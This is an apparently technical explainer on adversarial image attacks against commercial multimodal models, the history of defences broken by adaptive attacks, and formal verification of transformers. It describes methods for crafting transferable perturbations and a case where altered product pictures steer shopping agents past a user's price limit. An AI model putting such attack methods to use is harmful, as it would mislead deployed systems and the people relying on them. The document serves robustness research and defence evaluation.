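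Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a resemblance in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They took 1,000 captioned photographs and compared which ones different encoders represent as similar. The results matched across several late layers of two CLIP models and two open multimodal models, and some pairs of layers before the last matched more closely than the last layers did. Most earlier attacks had matched the altered photograph to the target only at the last layer, so the researchers built one that uses several late layers. They also derived a bound on transfer that, like the inequality above, assumes the secret model resembles the open ones. They acknowledge that their measurements don't prove this.

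### Results on ten models

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and chose the target pictures at random from a collection of everyday scenes. They computed the perturbations on three open CLIP models with a budget of 16/255, then sent the altered photographs to ten commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many companies' models. In one example, the original photograph showed an ostrich and the target showed people riding an elephant. Given the altered photograph, GPT-5.4 described a group of people riding an elephant through a shallow river.

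On average, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. M-Attack, a 2025 method, had a success rate of 36.2% with the same three CLIP models, and two methods from 2026 reached about 65% with larger sets of open models. The new attack's success rate ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok. The table shows the six models that the researchers also tested with smaller budgets.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | New attack, 8/255 | New attack, 16/255 |
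|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 52% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 53% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 57% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 59% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 25% | 79.7% |
| Average | 39.7% | 47.7% | 81.4% |

The individual results at 8/255 are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from about 100 photographs. If so, a difference of ten points between two models could be due to chance. Kimi's result is low enough to stand out, but at 16/255 Kimi was about as easy to fool as the others.

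The ten models vary in size and in how much about them is public. Nie and colleagues describe four of them as having public weights, although the attack didn't use those weights. The Gemini model was a preview of a small, cheap version. Grok is version 4.3 in the results table but 4.1 in the list of models, so it is unclear which one they tested.

The attack also worked when the researchers asked questions about the photographs instead of asking for a description. On 300 photographs from a standard question-answering collection, the average accuracy of six models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In another test, similar perturbations caused two commercial models to classify most of a set of harmful images as safe.

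### How the researchers counted successes

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. Another language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. A loose match could count, since the range from 0.5 to 0.7 was for descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details".

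Some of the answers mix the two pictures. When the photograph showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water, several models described geese or ducks beside a brightly coloured dock. When the photograph showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. An attack therefore counts as a success if the description includes the target's main subject, even if it also includes parts of the original.

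Unrelated descriptions are unlikely to get a rating above 0.5 often by accident. Under the same scoring, two older methods, AnyAttack and COA, succeeded 2.1% and 0.6% of the time on the ten models, so accidental matches can account for very little of the 77.1%.

The choice of threshold matters much more. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested 100 pairs of pictures at 16/255 and counted any rating of at least 0.3 as a success. The attack first covers parts of a photograph and asks a multimodal model about the result, to find which areas most affect the answer. It then concentrates the perturbation on those areas, still using only open encoders to compute it. In one version, the researchers put these questions to the commercial model itself, 121 per image. The table shows how that version's success rate changes with the minimum rating.

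| Minimum rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The same answers from Claude thus give a success rate of 70% or 7%, depending on how close a match is required. To check the lowest threshold, the researchers had three people judge 300 answers without seeing the ratings. These answers came from the version of the attack that puts its questions to an open model instead. People judged that 77.7% of the answers matched the target, compared with 79.3% under the automatic rule, and the two methods agreed on 93.7% of individual answers. This supports 0.3 as a test of whether the model describes roughly the right scene, and suggests that the stricter threshold of 0.5 doesn't inflate the September results. It doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate in detail.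 In a separate check for three keywords from each target, 91% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one keyword, but only 22% contained all three.

### Whether people can see a change of 16/255

Nie and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible but didn't test this on people, and their measurements give some reason to doubt it. At a budget of 16/255, the root-mean-square change was 0.0427, or about 11 steps out of 255. That is more than six times the average distortion Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet.

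How visible a perturbation is depends on what the photograph shows. If a perturbation raises the pixel values in one part of a plain grey wall from 128 to 144 and lowers those in the part beside it to 112, the first part gives off about 1.7 times as much light as the second on a standard screen. Most people would see the difference if the two parts were more than a few pixels wide. The same change is much harder to notice in leaves or gravel. With a budget of 8/255, the ratio is about 1.3, which can still be visible on a smooth surface.

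The shape of these perturbations may also make them easier to see. When Nie and colleagues amplified them, they found outlines of objects from the target picture, whereas older methods had produced more irregular noise. Some of the models seem to have detected the overlay. Gemini's output described one picture as a "surreal, composite image", and the output from ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described another as distorted and glitched. A person would almost certainly still recognise the original subject of each photograph, so the models' descriptions are errors. But some viewers would probably notice something wrong, and "imperceptible" is too strong a word without a test on people.

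The results at smaller budgets are therefore better evidence about changes that people can't see. The September attack's average of 47.7% at 8/255 is still high. In the October study, attacks at that budget succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini, but at most 5% on Claude, even with the lenient threshold. At 4/255, the rates were 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini and 1% on Claude. Success on these models falls quickly as the change becomes harder to see, whereas the white-box attacks on ImageNet networks needed only a step or two.

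### The effect of reasoning effort

Many commercial models can reason at length before answering, and users can often choose how much effort the model spends. Nie and colleagues found that their attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high effort, while the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 to 0.65. Given one perturbed image, GPT-5.5 correctly described the original photograph without reasoning but described the target at high effort. Across five levels of effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the attack's success.

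The six-point rise is weak evidence that reasoning makes attacks more successful. If this test also used about 100 photographs, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. By contrast, when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version of their attack that never queries the target model succeeded 64% of the time normally and 60% with extended thinking. That difference is also well within sampling error. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning has little effect either way.

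The likely explanation is that reasoning takes place in the language model, after the encoder has already produced misleading vectors. More reasoning can reveal a contradiction within the picture, such as sheep inside a speedboat, but it can't recover details missing from the vectors. If the vectors consistently represent an elephant in a river, careful reasoning may just produce a fuller description of the elephant.

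### Low and conflicting success rates

Not every attack transfers well, and the low success rates of AnyAttack and COA would have made the same ten models look almost immune. Each comparison used the same models, so the jump from 2% to 77% comes entirely from better attacks.

Results for the same attack on the same model also differ between laboratories. Nie and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded 42.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9%, despite using a more lenient threshold. The second study used 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.8% to 16.2%, so sample size can't explain the gap. The two groups used different images and sets of open encoders, and the company may have changed its service between the tests, but neither study isolates the cause. The published rates are therefore more useful for comparing attacks within one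 study than for ranking companies' models.

Newer models sometimes do better. In the July 2026 study *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues changed one word of a caption and perturbed the matching photograph within a limit of only 2/255. They then asked a model whether the photograph and the caption matched.

| Model | Success of the attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.4% |
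| GPT-5 Nano | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% |

Three older attacks also succeeded less often on the small GPT-5 models than on the small GPT-4.1 models. Ren and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 series is more robust, but another explanation fits equally well. They computed every perturbation on a single open model, ALBEF, so the GPT-5 models may just resemble ALBEF less than the GPT-4.1 models do. A transfer test can't distinguish a robust model from a dissimilar one, because attacks have low success rates on both.

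The changed word makes these figures harder to interpret. The attack may replace a word with one of a different meaning, so the caption may no longer fit the photograph, and a model would then be right to reject it. Changing the word also seems to have more effect than perturbing the image. In tests on open models, Ren and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP with a transformer encoder and measured how often the correct caption lost first place in a search by a version with a convolutional encoder. Changing only the word caused this 30.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% for perturbing only the image.

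Those image-only perturbations transferred poorly to models with different encoders. They disrupted 69.6% of searches on the model they were made for, but only 5.8% on the convolutional CLIP and 2.0% on ALBEF. The perturbation budget was very small, and the method was ordinary projected gradient descent, which isn't designed for transfer. Using more than one open encoder improves transfer. In the September study, average success on six models rose from 60.0% with one CLIP model to 81.4% with three.

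### From test images to deployed systems

A commercial model is usually part of a larger product, and a wrong description does harm only if something depends on it. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested such a case with AI agents that shop for a user. Each of 200 test screens showed an expensive product and a cheap one, and the user's instructions set a price limit. The researchers perturbed only the picture of the expensive product, with a budget of 8/255, and left its price readable.

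Given the perturbed picture, three commercial models from 2024 chose the expensive product 35% to 41% of the time, compared with 2% for the unaltered picture. Pasting the words "Best Deal" on the picture worked 13% to 19% of the time. When the researchers computed the perturbation on one open model instead of two, it worked only 9% to 13% of the time.

Qian and Kang point out that their test was simpler than a live shop. Each model made a single choice from a screenshot, and the attacker knew how the page would look. A real merchant controls the product's picture but may not know which products will appear beside it. The attack's success rate fell below 10% when the researchers combined more robust image encoders with a step that verifies a choice before acting on it, though accuracy on unaltered screens also fell somewhat.

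Other parts of a product could help or hurt an attacker, but these experiments didn't measure their effects separately. A website may shrink or compress a photograph before the model receives it, which removes some of the fine detail in a perturbation. Qian and Kang found that their perturbations still worked well after heavy JPEG compression, but that result may not hold for other attacks. Companies also replace models often, and Nie and colleagues warn against applying a result from one version to others in the same family.

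The experiments show that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect it from altered images. An attacker can mislead several widely used models without access to their weights and, in most of the tests, without querying them beforehand. The researchers made all the altered images themselves and didn't look for others among the pictures people upload, so the experiments don't show how often this happens outside research. Such images would also be hard to count, because the model often responds with a fluent description of a believable scene, and an operator would have to compare it with the image to discover the error.

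## Why surviving known attacks does not prove robustness

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, as two older attacks did with the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested. The same has often happened in tests of defences, which are changes to a network or its training meant to make it harder to fool. The designers attack their own network and report that most of its answers survive. Another group then finds an attack that works.

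### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training two networks of the same size. The second learns from the first network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant T, often 100, before applying softmax. After training, T goes back to 1. On one network, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

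That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified standard attack made a distilled network give 96.4% of handwritten digits a chosen wrong label. A month later, Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The defence had disabled the earlier attacks through a rounding error. A network trained at temperature T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times as large, and softmax no longer divides them by 100 once T returns to 1. A panda's margin of 1.5 over "gibbon" becomes 150, so softmax gives "gibbon" a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. The computer stores this as zero because the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it no longer shows the attack how to change the input. But multiplying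 every score by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary, so the nearest misclassified input is as close as before.

In the original tests on digits, raising the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. With their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no relation between T and the average distance to an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to reach the easiest wrong class from 0.17 to 0.36, which is still very small. The fast gradient sign method still failed when the attacker divided the scores by T again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

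### How a network can hide its gradient

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The network still has adversarial examples nearby, but its gradient no longer helps an attacker find them. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image is a single brightness value x, and two classifiers have these margins:

smooth: m(x) = 0.5 − x

step: m(x) = 1 if x is below 0.5, and −1 if it is above

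The two classifiers agree on every input. Both are right at x = 0.49 and wrong at x = 0.51. The smooth margin has a gradient of −1, so projected gradient descent (PGD) raises x and finds the error. The step margin has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the gradient is undefined, so PGD stays at 0.49. With a budget of 0.02, the classifier with the step margin would appear robust in the test, although its nearest error is just as close.

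Starting PGD at a random point within the budget would reveal this error a quarter of the time. That rarely works for a photograph, because random changes to 150,528 colour values mostly cancel out. A better approach is to take the label from the step classifier and the gradient from the smooth one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this into a general attack technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

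### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven had masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the conditions that the defences' designers had set. The table shows six of the nine defences, one of them in two versions.

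| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
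| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Another defence randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks, and later attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. Accuracy fell to 5% for a method that detects adversarial examples, and to 55% on handwritten digits for Defense-GAN, which was partly broken.

Thermometer encoding works much like the step classifier. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.61 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A small change to a colour value usually leaves the encoding the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp when they computed the gradient.

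Random resizing and padding causes a different problem for attackers, because the gradient changes each time the network runs. The designers had called an attack on many random versions at once "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of versions at each step of their attack.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists test results that suggest gradient masking. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Yet perturbations transferred from another network had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model with thermometer-encoded inputs to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.

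### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. They chose the defences to represent different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. But they did not choose them based on whether the attacks succeeded, and they reported every defence they chose.

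Eight of the re-tests give a before-and-after accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most used an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
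| EMPIR (earlier budget 0.1) | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The other five re-tests used different measures. One detector had caught 71.4% of adversarial examples in its designers' tests but caught none of the new ones. Another detector also caught none, and the classifier it protected fell to 0% accuracy. An attack on a generative classifier succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. A defence for digit images had a reported accuracy of over 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but changing about 15 was typically enough to fool the classifier, the same as without the defence. A speech-recognition defence raised the typical change needed to fool the system only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 steps.

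The ensemble diversity defence combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. It had no obvious gradient masking, and most of its apparent robustness came from attacks that stopped too early. Its designers had run PGD for 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The designers' attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
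| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which could have suggested that 10% was the true figure. The added attack works in the opposite direction, starting from a misclassified image far from the original and following the decision boundary back towards it.

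A simple calculation would have shown that the robustness reported for the defence based on error-correcting codes was too high. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and argued that the way accuracy fell as the budget grew showed there was no gradient masking. But when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than about 10% right, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the images.

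Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. The step classifier is one such defence against PGD.

### What AutoAttack improved

In 2019, Carlini and others published a checklist for testing defences, but papers that tried to follow it still overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that didn't depend on the user's skill. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to adjust.

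Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps twice the size of the budget and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far. One of them uses a loss designed to prevent the problem with defensive distillation. Its basic form is

(highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

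For scores of 9.0 for "panda", 7.5 for "gibbon" and 4.0 for the next class, the loss is −1.5/5, or −0.3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.3, so large scores can no longer make the gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified image. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark, valued for its fixed settings and variety of attacks.

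Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one. Tramèr and colleagues had examined four of the defences that AutoAttack was also tested on, and had completely broken two that AutoAttack broke only partly. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack for each of its more than 120 models.

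Combining attacks gives a better estimate of robustness than using only the strongest one. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the remaining 50. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 0%. Adding attacks can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. The result is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because all the attacks may miss the same adversarial example.

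### Why adversarial training has held up better

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for adversarial training, and in 2020 Croce and Hein called it one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. Adversarial training adds no steps, randomness or long computation to the network, so attackers can still follow the gradient. It also changes the weights in response to a fairly strong attack, which removes at least some of the errors on nearby inputs.

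The success of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Several defences combined adversarial training with gradient masking and did worse than adversarial training alone, because the masking weakened the training attack and the networks learned to withstand only weak attacks. With thermometer encoding, accuracy under a stronger attack was 30%, compared with 47% for ordinary adversarial training. ME-Net's accuracy was 32%, compared with over 40% for the same network with ordinary adversarial training.

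Ordinary adversarial training also relies on PGD finding nearly the worst perturbation, and nobody has proved that it does. Tramèr and colleagues faced this uncertainty when they stopped attacking asymmetrical adversarial training with its accuracy at 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts had lowered accuracy by only one more point, and the defence was simple enough to make masking unlikely. These are good reasons to think 37% is nearly right, but Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that without a proof their test will "ultimately always be empirical". The ensemble diversity defence's accuracy had also seemed to level off before a different attack reduced it to 0%.

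Adversarial training on perturbations bounded in one norm gives only limited protection against perturbations bounded in others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says that it becomes harder to use as models grow and that it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

The same paper describes a "persistent cycle" of new defences that adaptive attacks then break. The re-tests it cites date from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show how often newer defences fail. More recent evidence comes from privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defence designers had changed the gradients that such attacks use but kept testing with fixed attacks. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially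 more private information. In image classification, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness results depend heavily on the attack's settings.

### From broken defences to proofs

One successful attack refutes a defence, but Athalye and colleagues write that "a defender must show no attack can succeed". *Position* (2025) makes a similar argument. Each defence responds to particular attacks, so an attacker needs only one that it doesn't stop, and no number of failed attacks can rule out that such an attack exists.

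Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the alternative of verifying that "no adversarial examples exist in a neighbourhood of an input". A valid proof covers attacks not yet invented, so Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their re-tests. Even with gradient masking, a vulnerable classifier has no valid proof of robustness. For example, a proof that the step classifier is safe between 0.47 and 0.51 must account for its output on both sides of the jump. The output above 0.5 is wrong, so no valid proof exists.

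Measures that avoid attacks can also overstate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a score that estimates the local Lipschitz constant from gradients at randomly sampled points. For a classifier whose output is a step function, all the sampled gradients would be zero, so the estimate would suggest perfect robustness.

Work on proofs of robustness had begun before the 2018 re-tests. Dreossi and colleagues describe two methods from 2017. Huang and colleagues divided the neighbourhood of an image into separate points and searched them exhaustively, while Reluplex adapted an algorithm for linear problems to networks with ReLU units. The broken defences strengthened the case for such work, but in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that defences with proofs could not yet match adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the allowed perturbation was large.

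### Changes outside the region

A robustness proof covers only a specified region, usually all images within some norm of the original. This region can leave out changes that people barely notice. Brightening every colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph by one step out of 255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.5, more than ten times the certified radius of 36/255 reported for LipShiFT, a transformer-based model with tight Lipschitz bounds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* makes the same criticism of randomised smoothing, which gets its guarantees by adding noise, because the certified radius is typically smaller than a change people can't see.

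*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues as an attack that breaks defences with proofs of robustness. The attack makes smooth, natural-looking changes that are large in norm, so the altered image lies outside the certified region around the original. The defence can then issue a certificate for the altered image with the wrong label. This doesn't contradict any proof, because such a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby images, not that it is correct.

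One response is to define the region by the contents of a scene, such as the positions of cars on a road, instead of by pixel values. Dreossi and colleagues discuss searching over such descriptions and using a program to draw the corresponding pictures. Moving a car slightly is then a small change, even if it alters thousands of pixels. They also consider whether an error makes the whole system break its safety requirements, since some wrong labels have no effect on what a vehicle does. Both approaches need a precise model of the scene or the system, which is much harder to write down than a limit on pixel values.

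## Formal verification of transformers

To verify a classifier at an input x, one has to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score at every point within the budget. In terms of the margin m, the property is

m(x + δ) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It calculates a lower bound on the margin over this ball of radius ε. If the bound is positive, no attack within the budget can change the label. With more than two classes, the verifier compares the correct class with each wrong class separately. Repeating the calculation with larger or smaller budgets gives the certified radius.

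### Methods for earlier networks

Once we fix whether each ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is linear, and a standard solver can find its lowest margin exactly. But 100 undecided units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Exact methods such as Reluplex (2017) rule out large groups of combinations at once, which makes small networks manageable. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, also proved that the problem is NP-hard.

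Faster methods settle for a number that may be lower than the true minimum. A network with one input and one ReLU unit shows how they work. Suppose its margin is

m(x) = 0.5 + 2·ReLU(x) − x

and x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. An exact method checks two cases. The margin is 0.5 − x when x is negative and 0.5 + x when it is positive, so the lowest margin is 0.5 and the label is safe.

Interval bounds replace each quantity with its lowest and highest values. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct, but it does not prove robustness because it is negative. The calculation treats ReLU(x) and −x as independent, although −x is −1 only when x is 1, and ReLU(x) is then 1 rather than 0.

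Linear relaxation keeps this connection by bounding each unit with straight lines. The line αx never rises above ReLU(x) if the slope α is between 0 and 1, so

m(x) ≥ 0.5 + (2α − 1)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, the lowest value is again −0.5. With α = ½, x cancels out and the bound is 0.5, the exact answer. CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, draws such lines for every unit and works backwards from the scores. It ends with a linear function of the perturbation, c + Σgᵢδᵢ, that lies below the margin throughout the ball. For an ℓ∞ budget, the lowest value of this function is

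c − ε·Σ|gᵢ|

The fast gradient sign method uses the same sum to estimate how much one step raises the loss. The estimate is exact only if the network is linear, whereas CROWN's linear function is a proven lower bound, so CROWN's result holds for every allowed perturbation. For an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of g replaces the sum.

These faster methods soon handled fairly large networks. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) reported a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden units, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Each run took 133 seconds on average, and the proofs accounted for floating-point rounding errors. The method covered fully connected and convolutional networks but not transformers.

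### Guarantees from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Shao and colleagues used, gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label with a probability of at least p. If p is above ½, the result of the vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the radius is 0.5.

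The program estimates p from a sample because its exact value is unknown. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.61. The formula is a theorem, but the radius computed for a particular image has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies. The original network may still have an adversarial example much closer to the image.

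But the method works for a network of any design or size, as long as the network still classifies noisy inputs well. Shao and colleagues could therefore use it on ImageNet transformers far larger than the others in this section. The guarantees for those smaller networks are proofs about the network's own output.

### What attention adds to the problem

In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In self-attention, it has to multiply uncertain quantities by each other, because a perturbation changes both the queries and the keys, and later both the attention weights and the values. Shi and colleagues, who built the first verifier for transformers, bounded each product between two planes.

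Suppose a query entry q is at least q₁ and a key entry k is at least k₁. Then (q − q₁)(k − k₁) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁

The right-hand side is linear in q and k, so the verifier can carry it forward like any other linear bound. A similar argument gives a plane above the product. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane is −q − k − 1. It equals the true product when both entries are −1, but when both are 1 it gives −3 instead of 1. Each attention score is a sum of many such products, 64 in ViT-Base, so the errors accumulate.

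The softmax is the next difficulty. Shi and colleagues bound it in steps, starting with each exponential, then their sum, the reciprocal of the sum and finally a product. Each step gives a valid bound but loses some precision.

Attention also makes every position depend on every other. A verifier that works backwards from the class scores, as CROWN does, must track the link between each pair of tokens, so a sentence of n tokens needs about n² sets of coefficients for each pair of layers. Shi and colleagues reduced this number by a factor of about n by working forwards through the attention layers, writing each result directly as a linear function of the changed words. They worked backwards through the rest of the network. On a small Yelp classifier, this combined method took 26 seconds and certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.946. Working backwards throughout took 140 seconds and gave 0.947,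 while working forwards throughout took 12 seconds but gave only 0.599.

This efficiency depends on changing only a few words. An ordinary image perturbation changes every patch, so the forward method would have to track coefficients for all of them.

### Two tokens with the same value

A small example shows how much precision a verifier can lose at the softmax. Suppose a token attends to two others, and the perturbation can move its attention score for the first between 1 and 1.2 and for the second between 0 and 0.2. Both of those tokens have the value 1. The attention weights add up to 1, so the output is exactly 1 for every allowed perturbation.

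A verifier that bounds each weight separately doesn't find this. A weight is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and the other score is at its maximum, which gives the following ranges.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first token | 0.690 | 0.769 |
| Weight of the second token | 0.231 | 0.310 |
| Output, from separate ranges | 0.921 | 1.079 |

Each weight's range is as tight as possible, but combining the ranges introduces error, because the output could reach 1.079 only if both weights were at their highest together. If the correct label required an output above 0.95, the proof would fail even though the label is safe. In a deeper model, the next layer would take the range from 0.92 to 1.08 as its input and widen it again.

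*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removed this error. Raising a token's score raises the output if the token's value is above the current average and lowers it if the value is below. The output is therefore at its maximum only when every token with an above-average value has its highest score and every token with a below-average value has its lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier only has to find where to divide them. For 197 tokens, that leaves about 200 cases instead of 2¹⁹⁷. In the two-token example, every case gives exactly 1.

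Rezazadeh and Davoodi proved that no verifier can do better than their method if it knows only the range of each score. The method certified significantly more inputs in attention models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Improving on it requires information that the ranges leave out, because one perturbation moves all the scores and values together.

### Sentence classifiers with one to three layers

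Shi and colleagues repeated their Yelp test on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, changing one word's embedding at a time. The models again had one, two or three layers, each with four attention heads and 256 numbers per token. The table gives the average ℓ2 distances.

| Layers | Accuracy | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
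| 2 | 83.5% | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 83.9% | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The interval bounds shrink by a factor of around 600 or 700 with each extra layer, which makes them too small to be useful for transformers. The linear bounds are far better, covering 69% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word with one layer and 29% with three. For ℓ∞ distances the three-layer figure is only 13%, so the share covered also depends on the norm.

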